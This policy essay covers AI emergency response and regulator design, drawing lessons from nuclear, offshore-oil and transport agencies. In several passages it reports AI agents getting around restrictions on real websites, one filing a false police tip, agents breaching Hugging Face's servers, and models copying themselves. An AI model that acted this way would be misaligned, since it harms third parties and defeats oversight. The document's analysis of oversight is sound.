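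A developer could also have to report the same incident to several states on different timetables, while a state without a reporting law received no report. Keshav Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would be quick to set up, but states could share only what developers had reported.

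### The false police tip

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

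In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted very little police time. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

SB 53 would not have required a report, since nobody was hurt. More importantly, its 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident. A company that takes two months to notice an incident and then reports it within two weeks has met the deadline. The rule punishes companies for hiding incidents they know about but not for failing to look for them, and it might even make a cautious lawyer wary of searching thoroughly. Congress or a state could reduce this problem by requiring developers to review their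 models' activity on outside systems within a fixed time.

The law also doesn't require companies to tell victims. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected by an earlier set of incidents, in which an outside partner's tests had mistakenly connected Claude models to the internet, but it did so voluntarily. California already makes companies tell people when hackers have stolen their personal data, and a similar rule for AI would have required Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police directly. Victims are often best able to limit the damage, for example by changing a stolen password.

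### China's emergency plan

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidelines also divide emergency response into four phases much like the American ones, except that monitoring and early warning form a separate phase.

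On paper, this put China ahead of the United States. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report didn't mention risks from AI. But listing AI as a risk doesn't establish how to respond to it. Zhang and colleagues find that China's existing rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its preparations for an AI catastrophe are still underdeveloped.

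One proposal is to make developers commit to emergency measures in advance. Each developer would publish a frontier safety policy stating how it will test its models, which dangerous abilities it will look for, and what it will do if it finds them. For instance, it might promise to restrict access to any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. People can agree on what to do if a danger appears even if they disagree about whether it will. Developers also make the decision before they have a valuable product to lose.

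There is some evidence that such commitments work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on a forthcoming model, Astra, after the model reached a safety threshold for sophisticated cyberattacks. But voluntary promises are easy to drop. Eight of the 20 companies that pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety policies had failed to do so, including all three Chinese companies. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve a collective problem alone.

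For this reason Zhang and colleagues want China to make the policies mandatory. California's SB 53 suggests that a mandate isn't enough by itself. The law lets the state penalise a large developer that breaks its own policy, but the developer can rewrite the policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A regulator would have to set some minimum content to stop developers from weakening their policies too far.

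### Planning for one another's reactions

Organizations' emergency plans may not fit together, even if each is good on its own. If a model starts copying itself onto rented computers, the developer, several cloud companies and the government all have to act, and each one's best move depends on what the others do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies will neglect joint planning because they pay for it while everyone benefits. Uncertainty makes this neglect worse. In laboratory games where players have to pay into a common fund to avert a disaster, contributions collapse when nobody knows how much is enough.

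Mengesha proposes a public registry. A government body would write a set of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and contradictions. A company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met. Only the participants would see the detailed plans, because publishing them would help attackers.

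This would cost little compared with the damage it might prevent, and it would have addressed a weakness in July. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, while OpenAI's found stolen Hugging Face passwords in theirs. An agreed channel between the two companies might have exposed the link before 20 July. Choosing the scenarios is harder. British planners had prepared for influenza when Covid-19 arrived, and it seems unlikely that anyone would have planned for hundreds of agents coordinating through an internal software store.

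Some of the proposed measures depend less on predicting which emergency will occur. Somani and colleagues at RAND have developed procedures for detecting and containing a loss of control, and for escalating the response. Drawing on that work, Zhang and colleagues suggest that cloud companies watch for signs that a model is copying itself and cut off its access to hardware. Wasil and colleagues recommend a federal emergency unit for AI, a hotline with trained staff, regular drills, and inspectors stationed inside the leading companies, like the NRC's inspectors at reactors. The hotline and drills would be useful in almost any emergency.

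### Is there time to respond?

In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents found working passwords on 10 July, ran commands on the company's servers on 11 July and had administrator-level access to several groups of machines on 12 July. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is about as long as this whole sequence, and California's is five times as long. An agency that waits for a written report will usually respond too late to prevent the worst of the damage.

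The agency can be useful without being the first to respond, as FEMA is in floods. The developer, the victim and the cloud companies are the ones who can act within hours, so the government can help most by making sure beforehand that they know whom to call and what they are allowed to switch off. It can then warn the next likely victims.

A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would go further by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. This would fill the most obvious gap in the table at the start of this section, which is that nobody outside industry has the power to contain an AI system.

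The power to shut down a model would be hard to use well. Suppose officials think a model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster next week, and shutting it down for that week would cost its users $300 million. The expected loss from leaving it on is $1 billion, so they should shut it down if that would reliably prevent the disaster. But in 99 cases out of 100 there would have been no disaster, and the order would look like an expensive mistake. Officials who expect to be blamed for false alarms will tend to wait. Written triggers, agreed in advance, would make it easier for them to act and give developers some protection against arbitrary orders.

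The department would also need to know about the danger. In the OpenAI case, the best moment for an order was around 7 July, when the company had found a serious compromise and was about to restart its tests. Nobody in Washington appears to have known. By the time OpenAI understood the problem, it was already shutting the tests down itself. A resident inspector might have had as much trouble connecting the warnings as OpenAI's leaders did, but would have had less reason to want to restart the tests after two days.

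### After the weights are public

A shutdown order works only on a model that someone controls, so it can't stop copies that people have already downloaded. If there were 10,000 copies and the authorities somehow removed 99% of them, 100 would remain, and anyone who had one could make more.

This makes the theft of weights especially important to report, but SB 53 handles it badly. A developer has to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. By then the thieves may have had months to copy and retrain the model. If Cal OES heard about the theft on the first day, it could at least alert the police, cloud companies and likely targets while there were only a few copies to find. The European code handles this better because it treats the theft itself as a serious cybersecurity breach.

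When a developer has deliberately published a model's weights, governments can still restrict where people use the model. In early 2026 an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments. Regulators could not recall it, so they limited its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies and warned that it might delete important data. Such limits protect the organisations that obey them but do not stop criminals in other countries from using the software.

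The remaining defence is to strengthen the targets before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon. The best open models are currently some months behind the best closed ones, so an incident at a closed developer can give everyone else a few months' notice. Hospitals and utilities could use that time to fix the flaws the agents exploited and replace exposed passwords, but only if someone tells them what happened.

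## Combining and separating an agency's tasks

In the OpenAI incident, several teams each held part of the evidence, and nobody put the parts together in time. The same can happen between government agencies, which is a reason to give related tasks to one agency. For example, an agency that maps floods and insures houses can learn from insurance claims where its maps are wrong. But an agency with several tasks has to choose among them when money or time runs short, and it tends to neglect a task that is hard to measure or that obstructs another.

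### Why some tasks get neglected

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that agencies do worst when a goal is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. The main example is the US Forest Service, which has to produce timber and protect wildlife, soil and water. For decades it concentrated on timber, which is easy to count. The health of a forest is harder to measure, and protecting it often means cutting down fewer trees.

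Protection against rare disasters is even harder to measure. Suppose an agency issues drilling permits and also inspects rigs, and the chance of a major accident is 2% a year. The director moves half the inspectors to permit work, which doubles the chance to 4%. The chance of no accident over a four-year term is still 85%, and the director can point to the extra permits. Nobody in this example is corrupt, and Biber stresses that agencies can neglect a goal even without "capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

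Which task an agency puts first can also depend on outside pressure. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how regulators are organised, describes two financial regulators that each had to keep banks sound and protect bank customers. Politicians and the media pressed both to do more for customers. The British regulator did so enthusiastically and neglected the banks' soundness, while the Israeli regulator resisted. Britain was more exposed than Israel when the 2008 financial crisis came.

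Biber lists several remedies. Congress can take decisions back from the agency, split it, or order it to find better ways of measuring the neglected goal. It can also have a second agency monitor the first, with the power either to comment only or to block decisions. The US Fish and Wildlife Service can in effect block a decision when another agency's project threatens an endangered species. A power to block protects the neglected goal better but leads to more lawsuits and delay.

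After a disaster, politicians often choose to split the agency. They have done this to energy regulators at least three times.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and make sure the plants were safe. Critics complained throughout the 1960s that its safety rules were too weak. In hearings that began in 1972, scientists from its own laboratories said they doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as well as the AEC assumed in its rules. The AEC had also kept its most alarming accident study from Senator Gravel, which an agency without reactors to promote would have had less reason to do.

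Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It gave safety regulation to the NRC, which opened in January 1975, and reactor development to a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Safety was only one motive, since the 1973 oil crisis had also made politicians want a single agency for energy research.

The NRC began with the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived the split. But two months before the accident, the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement of the Rasmussen study's reassuring summary, which would have been more awkward for an agency that also promoted reactors. The accident probably changed the NRC more than the split had, so it is hard to say how much the split achieved.

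### The Minerals Management Service

The US government split the regulation of offshore oil between agencies, merged it into one and then split it again. Before 1982 the Bureau of Land Management sold the leases, and the Geological Survey supervised them and collected the royalties. The two agencies quarrelled over jurisdiction, duplicated some work and left other work undone. The Geological Survey was a scientific agency with little skill in accounting. A commission found that unpaid royalties and stolen oil were costing the government several hundred million dollars a year. In 1982 the Interior Department therefore put offshore leasing, safety and revenue collection into a new agency, the Minerals Management Service.

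In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. About a month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that the department would break up the Minerals Management Service, which handled offshore leasing, revenue collection and safety. The reasoning was that an agency that sold leases and collected money from oil companies would be reluctant to stop them from drilling. Revenue collection moved to a separate office in October 2010. A year later, leasing went to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

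In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) checked this reasoning against the agency's history and found the part about revenue weak. Revenue collectors and rig inspectors rarely met. In 2008, 56% of accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and 0.4% in Louisiana, compared with 5% and 69% of engineers and investigators. The two groups' computer systems were only partly linked, and offshore staff often failed to pass on corrected production figures revenue staff needed.

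Critics also objected that Congress let the agency fund part of its budget with rent from oil leases. But that rent came only from leases not yet producing, so the agency would have gained, if anything, by refusing permission to produce. Congress also set the amount in advance.

Leasing and safety staff did work closely together, often in the same offices, so a conflict between those tasks is more plausible. Some of the agency's scientists said that managers routinely overruled their warnings about environmental damage. The agency began discussing a safety management standard with the industry in 1991, but it became compulsory only after the spill.

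Carrigan attributes the emphasis on drilling mainly to politicians and the public. Regulation was an important subject at more than 20 congressional hearings in the agency's first 13 years, but at only one in the next 15 years. A 1995 law reduced royalties to encourage drilling in deep water, and a 2006 law directed the agency to try to lease almost six million more acres within a year.

That doesn't entirely excuse the agency's design. A separate safety bureau would have had its own budget and a director who wasn't also selling leases, so Congress might have found it harder to overlook safety. But the bureau would have depended on the same Congress, which wanted more oil.

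The breakup also had drawbacks. Separating leasing from safety took almost a year and a half, and the department acknowledged that the two new bureaus would still have to work closely together because both use the same geological and environmental studies. It is hard to tell from the number of disasters whether the breakup made drilling safer. If a spill that large happens once every 40 years on average, there is a 78% chance of a decade without one even if the breakup did nothing.

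### Japan's nuclear regulator

Until 2012, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials could move between regulating nuclear power and promoting it during their careers. A regulator who made trouble for the power companies therefore also made it for the ministry that decided the regulator's promotions.

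A parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident found that the regulator and Tepco, the plant's owner, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. Neither made sure the plant was protected. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what AI developers should have to document, cites research that calls this kind of behaviour "strategic overlooking". Officials followed the formal procedures while avoiding facts that would have forced them to act.

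In 2011 Japan's government planned to move nuclear safety regulation to the Environment Ministry. Parliament went further and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a commission that is attached to that ministry but makes its own decisions. It opened in September 2012 with many of the old agency's staff, and the law restricted their return to ministries that promote nuclear power. The commission wrote stricter rules on earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power, and each reactor had to meet them before restarting. In November 2024 it rejected a reactor for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor building. By the end of that year only 14 of 33 usable reactors had restarted.

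The old agency would probably not have done that. But after Fukushima, hostile voters and lawsuits would have made any regulator stricter, so the split was only part of the reason. The rule against returning to the old ministries may have mattered as much as the move, because it changed officials' career prospects.

### Keeping investigation apart from regulation

The case for separating investigation from regulation is that an accident may be partly the regulator's fault, and a regulator that investigates it has to judge itself. Congress created the NTSB in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, whose agencies regulate most transport. Congress cut those ties in a 1974 law, on the grounds that the board might have to criticise the department.

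The NTSB can recommend safety measures but can't require them. After a fire in the hold of an airliner in 1988, it recommended smoke detectors and extinguishers in holds of that type. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, declined to require them because it thought the benefits too small for the cost. In May 1996 a fire in the hold of a ValuJet plane killed all 110 people on board. The NTSB named the FAA's refusal among the causes, and the FAA then required the equipment. Congress also cut back the FAA's legal duty to promote air travel, which addressed the conflict between that duty and regulating safety without splitting the agency.

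The FAA might have reached the same conclusion if it had investigated, but it would have had to blame its own managers. The NTSB's independence did not protect the ValuJet passengers, because the board can only make recommendations. In Biber's terms, it is a second agency that can comment but can't block. The Department of Transportation has to respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days, so any refusal is on record.

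The NTSB is a separate agency with only about 400 staff, so it draws on outside expertise by inviting the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA to help gather the facts. It alone decides the cause. The law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes witnesses somewhat more willing to talk. The NRC, by contrast, investigates events at the plants it licenses. That works well enough for equipment failures such as a broken pump, but after Three Mile Island President Carter appointed an outside commission because the NRC's own conduct was in question.

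### Do agencies with mixed tasks perform worse?

Famous disasters are a biased sample, because hearings on an agency's structure usually follow failures. Carrigan therefore compared 144 US federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to about 1,000 programmes between 2002 and 2008. The scores, from 0 to 100, measured how far each programme had met its goals. Carrigan averaged them for each agency, giving more weight to larger programmes.

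| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored 9 points below the other two groups combined, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time. The gap stayed about the same when Carrigan adjusted for funding and compared agencies within the same department. Agencies that mixed different kinds of work but did not regulate usually showed no such gap.

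The mixed agencies did about equally badly on both kinds of work, averaging 49 for regulation and 48 for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view that such agencies sacrifice safety to promote an industry. If that were generally true, their promotional programmes should have done well.

Confusion among staff might explain a poor record on both. In federal surveys, 29% of employees at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. But allowing for this difference shrank the gap in scores by only 14%. Carrigan thinks much of the rest comes from the difficulty of coordinating tasks that depend on one another. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) later found that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting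 stances towards the same people or companies.

The comparisons have weaknesses. President George W. Bush's budget office awarded the scores, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored noticeably higher, although Carrigan adjusted for this in some of the comparisons. Only 11 of the agencies compared did nothing but regulate. The scores also measure whether programmes met their stated goals, which is weak evidence of how well an agency prevents a disaster that happens once in 40 years.

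The comparison also does not show that splitting a mixed agency would raise its score. Managing public land for logging, recreation and wildlife may be difficult however many agencies do it. Carrigan accepts that mixed agencies do worse on average but argues that combining tasks can still be better when the work depends on close coordination. The offshore regulator's history before 1982 supports this argument.

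A cheaper alternative is to separate the tasks inside one agency. Carrigan and Poole describe how managers can do this with separate offices, different kinds of staff and even separate computer systems. But these divisions block useful information as well as unwelcome influence. At the Minerals Management Service, the separation that kept revenue collectors from influencing safety inspectors also prevented the collectors from getting production figures.

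### When overlap is useful

Splitting an agency often leaves two bodies with overlapping duties. In a 1969 article, the political scientist Martin Landau defended such overlap, which reformers tend to regard as waste. Engineers give an aircraft more than one control system so that it can survive the failure of any one of them, and Landau argued that a government that removes every overlap has no protection when an agency fails.

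A second agency adds much less safety when it shares the first one's data or assumptions. If two agencies each miss 10% of serious dangers, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. But if half of each agency's misses happen because both rely on the same misleading data from a company, about 5% will. In Japan, a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, reviewed the regulator's work, but under its own 1990 guidelines, designers did not need to plan for a long loss of power.

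Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, avoid the word "redundancy" because it suggests that two agencies are doing the same thing, when more often each has authority over part of a problem. Congress keeps dividing authority this way, and Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies won't solve the resulting problems. They recommend better coordination instead. One agency can be required to consult another, respond publicly to its comments or get its consent. Agencies can also sign agreements that divide the work, or write a rule together.

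FEMA and the NRC already work this way on evacuation plans around nuclear plants, where FEMA knows more about shelters and buses and the NRC has the power to act. This coordination takes staff time and can fail when each agency assumes the other is watching, but it doesn't require Congress to redesign either agency.

### Who should draw the map, sell the insurance and respond

FEMA's flood mapping and flood insurance conflict less than promoting an industry and regulating its safety do, because an insurer that charges the right price wants an accurate map. But FEMA has often not been free to charge that price. Each time FEMA expands the flood zone, more voters have to buy its insurance, so the mapmakers' technical decisions cause political trouble for the people who run the insurance programme.

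FEMA has reduced this conflict by no longer basing insurance prices on flood zones, although the zones still determine who must buy insurance. Congress could go further and give flood mapping to a scientific agency. The Geological Survey already draws the national earthquake hazard maps, and it neither sells insurance nor enforces building codes. New Zealand's public insurer pays for earthquake monitoring, but a separate research institute runs the instruments, so the insurer gets the results without the people who set its levy controlling the measurements. The case for a full split is weaker for floods than it was for reactors, and requiring FEMA to give its claims data to outside researchers might achieve much of the benefit.

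Whether an emergency responder should also be a regulator depends on whether doing both jobs would put it at odds with the people it regulates and helps. Local fire departments both fight fires and inspect buildings, and crews learn where the exits are during inspections. The Coast Guard both inspects ships and rescues their crews, and it still performed well after Hurricane Katrina. In both cases, the owner of the building or ship has little choice about calling for help.

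The combination works worse after a flood. A town official who has spent a week helping a family may then have to decide that the damage has reached half the value of the house, so the family must raise it before moving back. The official has an obvious temptation to record 49% instead. An assessor from outside the town could make that decision more easily. A responder that depends on early, voluntary calls has a further reason to stay out of enforcement, because people may hesitate to call someone who can fine them.

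### Promotion, testing and investigation in AI

The American AI testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell their products. Japan's old nuclear regulator was in a similar position. The department can count exports and investment, but not the disasters that good testing prevents. Unlike the Japanese regulator, CAISI licenses nothing and has no rules to relax, so the more likely harm is that it would test less thoroughly or disclose less of what it found. The conflict of interest would become more serious if the Commerce Department gained the power to block models, as the main AI bills in Congress propose.

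Moving CAISSI elsewhere might not help by itself. Developers give it access voluntarily, partly because they regard it as a friendly point of contact. A stricter body without a legal right to test models could have fewer models to test, so that right probably has to come before or together with separation. Meanwhile, the department could let the centre publish its findings, apart from details that would help an attacker, without approval from trade officials.

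Completely separating promotion from safety is also less realistic for AI than it was for reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A common objection to such lessons is that AI has uses across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow technology. Civilian reactors are narrow too, so Congress could put their promotion in one agency and their safety in another. Nearly every department now wants to use AI, so an AI regulator would have colleagues with an interest in its decisions wherever in government it was placed.

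The National Security Agency has a different kind of conflict. Its director decides which AI models count as dangerous at cyberattacks, but the agency also breaks into foreign networks and could use such models itself. Its hacking experience helps it judge the models, but it may also have a reason to keep quiet about a weakness it would like to exploit. This is another reason to have outsiders check its work, provided they run their own tests instead of relying on the agency's data.

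The best argument for putting testing and investigation in one body is that they require some of the same skills, which few people have. Suppose CAISSI tests a model and finds no serious danger, and three months later the model shuts down a hospital network. Investigators would have to ask whether the test was too short, whether the model had recognised it as a test, and whether anyone had ignored a warning. CAISSI's staff would understand these questions better than almost anyone, but they would be judging their own work.

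The NTSB's arrangement would suit this problem. A small, separate board could borrow testers from CAISSI and engineers from the developer to gather the facts, but would decide the cause itself. It would need a legal right to see the developer's records, a right that METR and Redwood Research lacked when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Keeping its reports out of lawsuits would make engineers more willing to talk, though victims would have to prove their case with other evidence. CAISSI should have to respond to the board's recommendations by a fixed date, because a tester can learn most from the dangers it missed.

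## Independence, funding and staff

A separate board for AI accidents would help only if it could reach conclusions that powerful people dislike. A president may be able to dismiss its members, and Congress can cut its budget. The companies it investigates may also employ most of the people who understand the evidence.

### What independence is for

In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), law professor Rachel Barkow argues that lawyers pay too much attention to independence from the president. Congress often makes an agency independent because it fears capture by the regulated industry. Companies can afford to challenge every decision in court, and they lobby the politicians who set the agency's budget. They may later hire the agency's officials, and they hold much of the information the agency needs. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the 1990s, said members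 of Congress constantly threatened to cut the agency's budget if it regulated aggressively.

Companies can also benefit from a regulator's independence. A utility that has spent $10 billion on a reactor can't move it if the next president changes the rules, so it may not build one without some assurance that the rules will last. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* describes this as a commitment problem, which independent regulators help to solve.

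The table lists the main protections.

| Protection | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Several commissioners, with a limit on how many can come from one party | Capture of a single head; extreme decisions | Slower decisions, and less clarity about who is to blame |
| Fixed, staggered terms | Sudden policy changes under a new president | Voters wait longer for changes they voted for |
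| Removal protection | Threats of dismissal over policy | Poor performers are harder to remove |
| Own revenue | Budget cuts as punishment | Less control by elected politicians |
| Duty to publish | Suppression of unwelcome findings | Time spent removing trade secrets and details that would help attackers |
| Required qualifications | Appointment of unqualified loyalists | Fewer candidates, many of them from the industry |
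| Limits on later jobs | Leniency towards a future employer | Harder recruitment |

Most formal protections for an agency's independence are weaker than they look. The average presidential appointee leaves after about two years, whatever the official term. Barkow cites research showing that Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush needed an average of 20 months to get majorities from their own parties on independent commissions. After that, the commissions mostly followed the president's priorities. A minority commissioner can still publish a dissent, which alerts Congress and the press to a questionable decision.

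Barkow therefore recommends combining several protections and letting state attorneys general enforce the law as well. New York's attorney general pursued abuses on Wall Street that the SEC had left alone. The attorneys general of California and New York could do the same for AI, since they enforce the reporting laws described earlier.

Nicholas Bagley points out in his reply, *Agency Hygiene* (2010), that this advice doesn't cover what to do about an agency that industry has already captured. Congress could redesign the agency, but that might take a very long time. This is a good reason to put the protections in the law that creates an agency. Congress has yet to write that law for AI.

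### Removal protection after Trump v. Slaughter

In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Congress gave similar protection to the leaders of dozens of other agencies, including the NRC but not FEMA. From January 2025 President Trump dismissed dozens of protected officials, and members of at least eight agencies sued.

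One of them was Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled the 1935 decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Court held that the FTC exercises that power by issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies.

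The ruling formally covers only the FTC, but the NRC also issues binding rules, as well as licences and fines, so its commissioners have probably lost their protection too. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history. On the same day, it ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, could stay in the job while the case continued, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

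An AI regulator that could block a model would also exercise executive power, so Congress probably couldn't protect its head from dismissal. Congress would have a better case for protecting the head of a body that only tested models or investigated accidents, because that body wouldn't give companies orders. But even that case is uncertain, because the old exception for expert commissions without much executive power came from the 1935 decision.

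Congress can still set rules for how a commission decides. It could require a quorum, as it does for the NTSB, or a supermajority. If a five-member commission can have at most three members from one party, a four-vote rule requires support from at least one member of the other party. However, a president who can dismiss members could remove the two from the other party and leave their seats empty, and the commission would then be unable to decide anything.

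For AI, the effect of such a deadlock would depend on the default rule. A deadlocked commission would block every release if developers needed its approval first, but it would block none if developers could release a model unless the commission objected.

### The NRC since 2025

In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, rewrite its rules and cut staff. The order also told it to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. This partly brings back the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power, which Congress tried to end by splitting the Atomic Energy Commission. But Congress had also told the NRC in 2024 not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

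Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said he was dismissed without cause. Another order, from February 2025, required independent agencies to send important draft rules to the White House for review. Earlier presidents had exempted these agencies from such review. Barkow had warned that these reviews give industry another place to lobby, with less public scrutiny than at the agency.

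The May order led the NRC to cap many licensing and service fees, as announced in *NRC Finalizes Fee Rule to Increase Cost Certainty* (2026). The NRC bills applicants by the hour, so a slow review used to cost the applicant more. If a fee is capped at $10 million and the review takes $14 million of staff time, other licence holders would presumably have to pay the remaining $4 million, because the law requires the NRC to recover nearly all its costs from fees. Managers therefore have more reason to finish reviews quickly.

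Reviews have become faster. In December 2025 NRC staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming about eight months before their original target. The staff may simply have wasted less time, and members of both parties had long complained about delays. It will be hard to tell from the accident record any time soon whether faster reviews have reduced safety, because even at twice the estimated risk there would probably be no core damage accident for decades.

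The effect of Hanson's dismissal is also hard to measure, because a commissioner who stays silent to keep a job leaves no dissent to count.

### Where the money comes from

The NRC charges fees to the companies it regulates, while taxpayers fund FEMA. American brokers fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit body that regulates them under the SEC's supervision.

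| Body | Main source of money | Amount | Who sets the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Fees on licence holders and applicants | $819 million in fees, out of a budget of $972 million, in fiscal 2026 | Congress |
| FEMA's disaster fund | Taxpayers | $22.5 billion in regular funding for fiscal 2025, plus $29 billion in an emergency law | Congress |
| FINRA | Fees on brokers | More than $1 billion a year | Its own board |
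| CAISSI | Taxpayers | About $10 million a year | Congress and the Commerce Department |

The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets an annual fee of about $5.55 million for each operating power reactor. With 95 reactors, that comes to about $528 million, or 64% of the agency's fee income. If one reactor closed, the fee for each of the others would have to rise by about $59,000, or about 1%, to make up the difference. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to charge. If five developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million, and if one left, the others would each pay $25 million. The regulator might then hesitate to do anything that could drive a developer away.

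Fees also give the NRC less independence than they seem to, because Congress still decides how much it can spend. The Federal Reserve has more freedom, since it can charge its member banks without asking Congress for money.

Charging fees can even make capture worse if companies can choose their regulator. Barkow describes how two federal banking regulators competed for banks and their fees by shielding the banks from state consumer protection laws. Congress abolished one of the two after the 2008 financial crisis. An AI law that let developers choose among several paid inspectors could create the same problem.

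Guaranteed funding is of little use to an agency if its head chooses not to take it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funding from the Federal Reserve so that it doesn't depend on yearly votes in Congress. In February 2025 its acting head, a Trump appointee, declined to request the next instalment.

Taxpayers fund FEMA because a hurricane has no operator to charge. But a disaster can come when little of the year's budget is left. When the fund ran low in August 2023 and again in August 2024, FEMA postponed long-term rebuilding projects to keep enough money for emergencies. An AI agency might need both fees for routine tests and a taxpayer-funded reserve for a sudden crisis.

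FINRA's model makes hiring easier because it allows salaries closer to those in finance. FINRA's chief executive has earned more than $3 million a year. But the model also weakens public control. Industry representatives sit on FINRA's board, although public members outnumber them, and the federal freedom of information law doesn't apply to it. Courts may also limit what a private regulator can do. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

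### CAISSI's first three years

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, soon after President Biden issued an executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. That June the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became CAISSI.

The centre went on testing models, and the Federation of American Scientists credits it with rigorous evaluations after the first renaming, so "dismantled" is too strong a word in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026), which says the government "dismantled and repurposed" the institute in less than two years. But the centre's main task and existence depend on decisions that a commerce secretary can reverse. Members of both parties have introduced bills to establish it in law. Asterisk's *AI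 policy must fail gracefully* argues that such laws help expertise survive a change of administration. A law would make the centre harder to close, though it couldn't guarantee good leadership or enough money.

The centre's leadership has been unstable. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also running the centre. It had stopped publishing its reports on AI models, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

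The centre's budget of $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee cost $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and office expenses, the budget would cover about 33 people and leave nothing for computing. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that an adequate centre would need 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The federation wants a bigger centre, so its estimate may be too high, but Britain's spending of roughly $80 million falls within the yearly range.

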